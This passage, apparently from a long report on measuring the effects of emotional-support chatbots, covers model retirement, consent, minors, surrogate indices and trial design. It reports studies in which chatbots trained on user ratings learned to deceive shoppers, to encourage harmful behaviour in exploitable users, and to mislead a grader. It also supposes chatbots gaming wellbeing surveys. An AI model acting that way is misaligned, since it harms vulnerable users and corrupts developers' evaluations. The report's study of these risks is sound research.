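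Newer models may last even less time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives 13 November 2025 as the release date of GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four months later. A six-month trial like the Mindsurf one could not have been completed with GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT.

The lead in capability changes even faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the group's index, which combines results from many tests, for about a year from March 2023. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, the lead would change three or four times during a six-month trial. But users may stay with a model after it loses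 the lead, and some people preferred GPT-4o long after stronger models had appeared. For a study of emotional support, the date a model leaves the product therefore matters more than the date another model overtakes it.

Researchers in other fields have the same difficulty. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy et al., 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of specific language models in biomedical abstracts. In 42% of them, the developer had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within the next two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a third appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

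Scientists also seem to be using each new model for less time. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) measured how long each of 57 models stayed above half its peak use in research papers. That period was 23% shorter for each later year of release. She excluded models that were still gaining users because their peak could not yet be measured. This could make recent models look more short-lived than they are, but she excluded few models, and the trend held when she required a minimum age.

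Updates within a product are harder to track. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's update records, so they could not tell whether their participants had used much the same chatbots all year. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend that researchers report the exact version of a model and, when a study needs to be repeatable in the long term, use open-weight models, which anyone can store and run. Kirk and colleagues used one such model, Llama, to compare warm and cold chatbots, so another team could repeat that trial years from now. But most people who seek comfort from AI use commercial assistants with memory, voice and safety filters that a stored model lacks.

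### Findings that may outlive a model

Some results depend mostly on people. Whichever model is used, break-up distress will still fade on its own, and people will still seek help on bad nights. Ratings after a first conversation will probably also still overstate how engaging a chatbot will be a month later, since novelty wears off with most products.

Comparisons between ways of replying may also hold for newer models. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer replies that take their side, and Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar preference in separate experiments. A new model could flatter people less, but its users would probably still like flattery. The direction of such a result is more likely than its size to stay the same, and the result is more credible when several teams find it with different models.

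Figures that describe one system's replies will become outdated fastest. In the advice trial, 0.09% of GPT-4o's replies could have been harmful, but we can infer little from that rate about its successors, which may be safer in ordinary conversations and less safe in very long ones. The benefit of a chatbot over no chatbot is also hard to generalize to later trials, because newer models may help more while control groups increasingly use chatbots too.

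Researchers could make results easier to compare over time by including the same stored open-weight model as a condition in each trial. If one version of an assistant did 0.1 SD better than that model in one trial and the next version did 0.1 SD worse in the next trial, the decline would be a reason for concern, provided both trials recruited similar people.

### Consent and safety monitoring

People who agree to months of follow-up need to know what researchers will ask, who will read their conversations and how to leave. Luettgau and colleagues told participants that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution. They stored chats only on their own secure system and gave everyone information about mental-health support after each session. They limited the study to a single conversation with members of the general public partly for ethical and safety reasons.

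The team trained the filter for GPT-4o's replies on examples of advice that clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors had graded for harm. The experts often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team discarded the ratings of the least consistent graders and the examples on which the remaining graders still disagreed. The finished filter told safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy, but the test included only examples that experts could agree about. It may do worse on borderline replies, such as advice to stop speaking to a parent.

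If a survey asks about suicidal thoughts, a qualified person has to see the answer soon enough to act on it, including at weekends, because an automatic filter can't phone someone in danger. Large clinical trials often have an independent committee that can review each group's results during the trial and stop it if one group is being harmed. A company that randomly assigns its users to different versions of a companion for six months has good reason to appoint one too, because its staff may be slow to recognise a problem with a popular version.

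Participants have a right to stop without explaining why, but someone who suddenly stops answering may be unwell. Researchers can ask at the start whether they may check on a participant once after a missed survey, and whether they may contact a friend. Ines might agree to a text message but not to a call to her sister. If she replied "I'm fine, just busy", the researchers would also learn something about why her answers are missing.

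### Studies with minors

The deactivation study's sister project on Character.AI and the advice trial both recruited only adults. But Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, more than half of them at least a few times a month. Results from adults with an average age of about 30 are weak evidence about 14-year-olds.

Ethics committees usually want both a parent's permission and the teenager's own agreement for a study of younger teenagers. Asking a parent for permission can reveal that a child secretly uses a companion app. If those children stay away, the study will miss the ones whose use most worries researchers, and weighting cannot correct for their absence if nobody has recorded anything about them. A committee may sometimes allow teenagers to take part without a parent's permission, but the researchers then need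 another adult who can step in, such as a school counsellor.

Teenagers also need to know beforehand what will stay private. A team might promise not to show parents any conversations, but explain that it will tell a responsible adult if a participant seems to be in immediate danger. If researchers promised more privacy than that and then broke the promise, the teenager could lose trust in them during a crisis. Promising too little might lead participants to hide what the study is trying to measure.

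Researchers should be especially reluctant to give a companion app to teenagers who don't already have one. With existing users, they could compare the current version with one that has stronger safeguards, or test a short break with support available. Someone should watch for signs of distress throughout, and the team should decide before the first conversation what would make it stop the trial.

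## Using outcome measures alongside preference training

Developers could not simply train a chatbot on answers to a wellbeing questionnaire, even if every user filled one in six weeks after starting to use the chatbot. Preference training needs a score for each reply, but the questionnaire gives one score that reflects hundreds of replies and everything else that happened in those weeks. This is an example of the credit-assignment problem, the task of working out which actions produced a delayed result.

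### One score for 200 replies

Suppose Ines reads 200 replies over six weeks, and her wellbeing rises by 12 points out of 100 in that time. The table lists the true causes, which nobody can observe.

| Cause | Effect of each | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time passing | | +9 |
| A new flatmate | | +4 |
| 40 helpful replies | +0.1 | +4 |
| 150 replies that changed nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 10 harmful replies | −0.5 | −5 |
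| Everything together | | +12 |

Together, the replies lowered the user's wellbeing by one point, but the developer sees only the overall gain of 12 points. If the developer divides that gain equally among the replies, each gets a reward of 0.06, and training makes the harmful replies more likely along with the helpful ones.

Data from more users would help, but the developer would need a great many. Suppose a chatbot sends each person 200 replies, and writing all of them in one style rather than another raises the person's final score by 0.1 SD, or 0.0005 SD per reply. A trial that gives each person a single style throughout needs about 3,140 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, style explains only 0.25% of the variation in people's scores. If the developer instead chooses the style at random for every reply, most people get about 100 replies in each style.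 Because people then differ much less in what they received, the trial needs 200 times as many people, or about 630,000. To detect the effect of style in one particular reply, such as the fifty-seventh, it would need about 63 million people in each group.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that as the delay between a reply and its outcome grows, feedback on outcomes becomes sparse and noisy, so training follows whatever feedback is plentiful, such as approval. In their example, someone keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship. Rating each reply separately would not penalise this repetition.

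Some researchers shorten the delay by rewarding progress within a conversation. *MICA* (2026) describes scoring each turn by how far it moves the user towards a better emotional state, with added credit for later gains. Others score replies against written criteria because there is no single right empathetic reply. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes changing the weights of these criteria during a conversation, because a user may need reassurance at first and practical guidance later. Both methods make training easier, but a conversation that ends well may still not improve the user's wellbeing over the following month.

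### Checking a finished model

Developers can avoid most of the credit-assignment problem by using outcomes to judge a finished model. They randomly assign people to the old or new version and compare how the two groups are doing later, without having to know which replies made the difference. Anderson and colleagues recommend starting this way, with follow-up surveys that users opt into, and using the answers for training only once researchers have validated them. They also recommend repeating the evaluation after every major update.

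In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a Google paper, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) write that long-term findings usually arrive after development and rarely inform a model's objectives, training data or evaluations.

Online platforms have more experience with the same difficulty. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, but most are far too short to measure the long-term results their managers care about. At least seven platforms do run some experiments on single features for three months or longer.

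The experts considered it rare for an effect to change direction over time. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time, which strongly suggests that short tests do not usually mislead. But the experts identified changes to content quality as an exception. For a random group of users, Facebook weakened the parts of its ranking system that held back clickbait. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Flattery may follow the same pattern, since it appeals immediately and may become less welcome.

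These platforms also mostly compared early activity with later activity. The workshop found that it is often hard to find a better predictor than an early measurement of the outcome itself. For a supportive chatbot, that would mean using wellbeing after two weeks to predict wellbeing after six months. The finding doesn't suggest that a thumbs-up would predict later wellbeing as well.

### Calibrating early signals

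A developer who has run one long study can use it to make better predictions from short ones. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a method for this called the surrogate index. Researchers use the long study to learn how early signals predict a later outcome, then apply those predictions to the people in a new experiment:

index(*s*, *x*) = average later outcome, in the long study, of people with early signals *s* and starting characteristics *x*

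predicted effect = average index with the new version − average index with the old version

Suppose a long study shows that each extra point of mood after one week predicts 2 more points of wellbeing at six months, and that having contacted a friend predicts 5 more points. A later experiment lasts only a week.

| Signal after one week | Old version | New version | Predicted gain at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
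| Average mood out of 10 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| Share who have contacted a friend | 40% | 50% | 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 |

The new version's predicted effect is 1.5 points. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind such a prediction:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing apart from the recorded characteristics influences both which version people get and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this.
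- **Surrogacy.** Once researchers know someone's early signals and starting characteristics, knowing which version they used adds nothing to the prediction.
- **Comparability.** People with the same signals and characteristics do equally well later in both studies.

A new model can easily break the last two assumptions. Suppose the new version is so ready to settle every decision that people slowly lose confidence in their own judgement, which lowers their wellbeing by 3 points by the sixth month. Their mood and social contact after a week don't reflect this loss, so surrogacy fails. The true effect is a loss of 1.5 points instead of the predicted gain of 1.5.

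Comparability fails if the new version changes why people feel good. In the long study, better mood after a week may have come mostly from solving a problem. If it now comes from flattery, a one-point gain in mood might lead to only a 0.5-point gain in later wellbeing, and the true effect would be 0.75 points, half the prediction.

Confounding can also make the predictions wrong from the start. A secure job, for example, may improve both this week's mood and wellbeing in six months. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such confounding makes the index overestimate later effects. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer to learn the relationship from experiments, checking whether versions that improved the early signals also improved the later outcome. This requires at least as many long experiments as the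 index has signals, and few companies have that many.

The method has worked in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares predicted effects with revenue after 18 months and finds that the two were indistinguishable once the first month had passed. But early revenue is a good guide to later revenue, and a good mood on one day is probably a much weaker guide to recovery months later.

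Developers can calibrate automated graders in a similar way. A language model can grade thousands of replies cheaply, but its grades may not match what the developer cares about. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) collect expensive, trusted labels for a small share of the replies, learn how the cheap grades relate to those labels, and use that relationship to correct the remaining grades. In a test with about 5,000 prompts and five systems, labelling 5% of the replies was enough to rank pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost. Confidence intervals calculated from the uncorrected grades never contained the right value.

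They also check the correction on each new system with a small fresh sample of trusted labels. In their test, this check caught a system designed to mislead the grader. A developer could check a surrogate index the same way, by following some users of each new version until the later outcome is known. The sample would have to be large, because detecting an average error of 0.05 SD takes about 3,100 people, or fewer if the index predicts individual outcomes well. The results would also arrive months later, so the check can correct a release decision but not speed it up.

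### Predicted outcomes as a reward

The most ambitious use of outcomes is to train a model on them. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, which take different amounts of effort to collect. The easiest to collect are features of single replies that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting someone to consider another person's view or comforting them without endorsing their account. Researchers would still have to show that these features lead to better outcomes. The hardest to collect are comparisons of whole courses of conversation by how people fared afterwards, for example by how much they regretted their decisions.

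Between these is a value model, which reads part of a conversation and predicts how things will eventually turn out. Developers can reward each reply by the change in that prediction:

reward for a reply = prediction after the reply − prediction before it

If the predictions are 60, 62, 59 and 63, the rewards for the three replies are +2, −3 and +4. They add up to 3, the difference between the last prediction and the first, so the model gains nothing by upsetting someone and then consoling them. When developers add these rewards to a reward for the real outcome, they speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. If they use the predictions alone, the model may learn to produce conversations whose outcomes the value model overestimates.

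*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes using long-term measures as constraints as well as rewards. For instance, a developer could train a model for approval but reject any change that raises predicted dependence above a limit. This is a plan for future work, and it requires a measure that can detect changes in dependence.

### Feedback with hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to base feedback on consequences without waiting for them. Their chatbot advised shoppers who could not see all of a product's features. In ordinary training, a language model played the customer and rated the advice immediately. Ratings rose during this training, but customers' real benefit fell because the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In hindsight simulation, the evaluator was told how the purchase would turn out before rating the advice.

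Two hundred people then used the two trained chatbots. Benefit was −1 for a purchase that didn't meet the person's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, with 1 for the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the advice (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
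| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

Hindsight simulation is much harder to apply to emotional support. Whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about it. Liang and colleagues rely on this, because a chatbot can't improve its rating by misleading the customer if the conversation doesn't affect the simulated facts. But when Ines asks for comfort, the outcome is her own state, which the conversation is supposed to change. A simulator would have to predict how a reply affects her over six weeks, and a chatbot could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. The method is more promising for concrete advice, such as whether to send an angry message tonight.

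### What happens when models train on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed before the GPT-4o update how badly training on user feedback can go. The researchers trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. The model had safety training and behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging these users.

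The team then made only some users easy to exploit, describing them in their background information as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others sensible advice, so an average across all users would barely have changed.

Mixing safety examples into the training did little to stop this, although the model then did better on standard safety tests. Having another language model filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

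The researchers created the conditions that rewarded manipulation, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward it. It does show that a model can find and exploit users who would, if they exist. About five months later, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, which included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among several changes.

That July, Meta reported its own experiment with user feedback in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The company trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart from users. About one message in a thousand got one. Meta combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline and had a noticeably bubblier tone, but its helpfulness and safety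 scores fell. With too much weight on hearts, a model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted a later outcome. New users whose share of first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. In 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* described similar work on the companion platform Chai, where researchers rewarded replies likely to keep a conversation going and tracked user retention for 30 days.

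Companies have already linked training to a delayed outcome, but that outcome was whether people came back. Denton and colleagues describe the same pattern in recommender systems, whose designers moved from counting clicks to measuring what they called long-term value, mostly by retention. A surrogate index would not correct this, because it would only predict more accurately whether Ines will return.

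### The case for ratings and the case for outcomes

Ratings are plentiful and specific to a single reply, and they also leave the judgement to the user. A widower who enjoys telling a chatbot about his day may not want to become less lonely by a researcher's standard, and training the chatbot to send him to a social club could make his evenings worse.

The case for measuring outcomes is that most people seek support in order to sleep, cope, decide or feel less alone, and a rating doesn't record whether they succeed. Ratings are also biased toward what people want at the moment of rating, which may differ from what they want the next morning.

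Critics object that training for wellbeing is paternalistic, because a company would decide what is good for people and steer them towards it. Denton and colleagues add that standards of wellbeing vary between people and cultures, so developers must state whose welfare they are pursuing and over what period. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies should offer a wellbeing mode without imposing it. Users would choose whether the assistant does as they ask, thinks with them or challenges them. It would briefly explain any disagreement, and they could overrule it. The proposal avoids coercion by giving users these choices, but its proponents concede that defaults and labels still influence what people choose.

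Developers can also let users define the outcome. Ines might say at the start that she wants to stop dreading the evenings, and developers could ask about that at follow-up, along with her symptoms. These goals are harder to compare between people and can change for good reasons. Using them still respects her judgement more than relying on a thumbs-up at one in the morning or a score that someone else chose.

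Privacy is another objection, since following people for months means collecting sensitive answers. Anderson and colleagues agree that this collection must be voluntary and minimal. They point out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives, and that nobody outside the companies checks this.

Outcome targets can be gamed too. At the platform workshop, one participant described how a team that knows activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 could send users a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity would rise, but it would no longer predict day-60 activity. A chatbot trained on wellbeing scores could learn to talk people into giving cheerful answers, or to discourage the most distressed users from returning, so that fewer of them take the survey.

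Some gaming can happen even if developers never train on outcomes. Suppose a company tests 50 equally good versions, and chance moves each version's average score by about 0.05 SD. The highest-scoring version will typically appear about 0.11 SD better than the average, and the company may release it for that reason.

To make outcome measures harder to game, developers should retest the winning model with new people, keep at least one outcome out of training, have someone outside the product team collect that outcome, and use intention-to-treat analysis. Outcomes can still be gamed, but misleading improvements in sleep, contact with friends and an independent interview are harder to produce all at once than a heart reaction from a user.

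### Comparing two versions in stages

Suppose a developer wants to use both ratings and outcomes to evaluate a new version of its assistant. The new version suggests contacting other people more often than the current one does. The developer recruits 20,000 adults who already discuss personal troubles with the assistant and agree to take part. It randomly assigns half to each version and leaves both versions unchanged for the main eight weeks.

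| Stage | Who takes part | What the developer collects |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All 20,000 | Wellbeing (WHO-5), loneliness and a personal goal |
| First two weeks | 500 in each group, before the others begin | Early signs of common faults |
| Next eight weeks | Everyone | Instant ratings and safety checks |
| First and last fortnight of use | 1,000 chosen at random from each group | One mood report a day, at varying times (EMA) |
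| After eight weeks of use | Another 4,000 chosen at random from each group | WHO-5 as the main outcome, then loneliness, dependence and the personal goal |
| Six months | The same 4,000 | The same questions |

Starting with 4,000 people per group allows for 20% dropout and leaves about 3,200, enough to detect a difference of 0.05 SD after adjusting for starting scores. Paying these 8,000 people for surveys at the deactivation trial's rate of $22.25 each would cost about $178,000. The mood reports are less sensitive and can detect only differences of roughly 0.1 SD or more in each fortnight, but they show whether a difference appears early and then fades. Both groups answer the questions outside the chat so that neither version of the chatbot can influence people while they are answering.

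The team sets its decision rule before any participant starts. It will release the new version only if the whole 95% interval for that version's effect on WHO-5 scores lies above −0.05 SD and safety checks have not stopped the trial. The team can use ratings to fix an irritating phrase in the next version, but not to overrule the main outcome.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 71% of the replies they rate from the old version and 66% from the new one. After eight weeks, wellbeing is 0.04 SD higher in the group using the new version, with an interval from about 0.005 to 0.075. The developer releases the new version despite its lower ratings. If the difference had been −0.03 SD, with an interval from about −0.065 to 0.005, the developer would have kept the old version.

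An independent committee monitors serious harm, which the plan defines as self-harm, a psychiatric hospital admission or a crisis that a clinician confirms. The committee can't rely on conversations alone to find these events because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Every participant therefore answers the same short safety questions every two weeks, and staff follow up on worrying answers the same day.

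An automated classifier can help find other people at risk. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations. At that rate, 60,000 participant conversations a week would give staff about 200 to review, and probably more in a group that uses the assistant for support.

The committee compares the groups after two, four, six and eight weeks. With *a* people harmed in the old version's group and *b* in the new one's, it pauses the trial if

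b − a > 2 × √(a + b)

If 12 people are harmed in the old group and 22 in the new one, the difference of 10 is below the limit of 11.7, so the trial continues. If 25 are harmed in the new group instead, the difference of 13 exceeds the limit of 12.2, so the trial pauses. If the versions are equally safe, each check has roughly a 2% chance of wrongly flagging the new version, and the chance of this happening at least once in four checks is at most about 9%. This risk is acceptable because a needless pause does much less damage than a missed harm. The committee can also pause the trial after a single event if a reply seems to have contributed to it. In either case, staff contact the people affected and offer them support before changing the version they use.

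After release, the 4,000 people in each survey group keep their assigned versions until the six-month survey, unless the committee objects. The developer can then test whether ratings, early mood and wellbeing at eight weeks predicted the later results. One comparison of two versions is not enough to build a surrogate index from experiments alone, but it can show that an index predicts poorly. If the new version looked better at eight weeks and worse at six months, the developer should withdraw it and stop using the eight-week score to approve similar changes.
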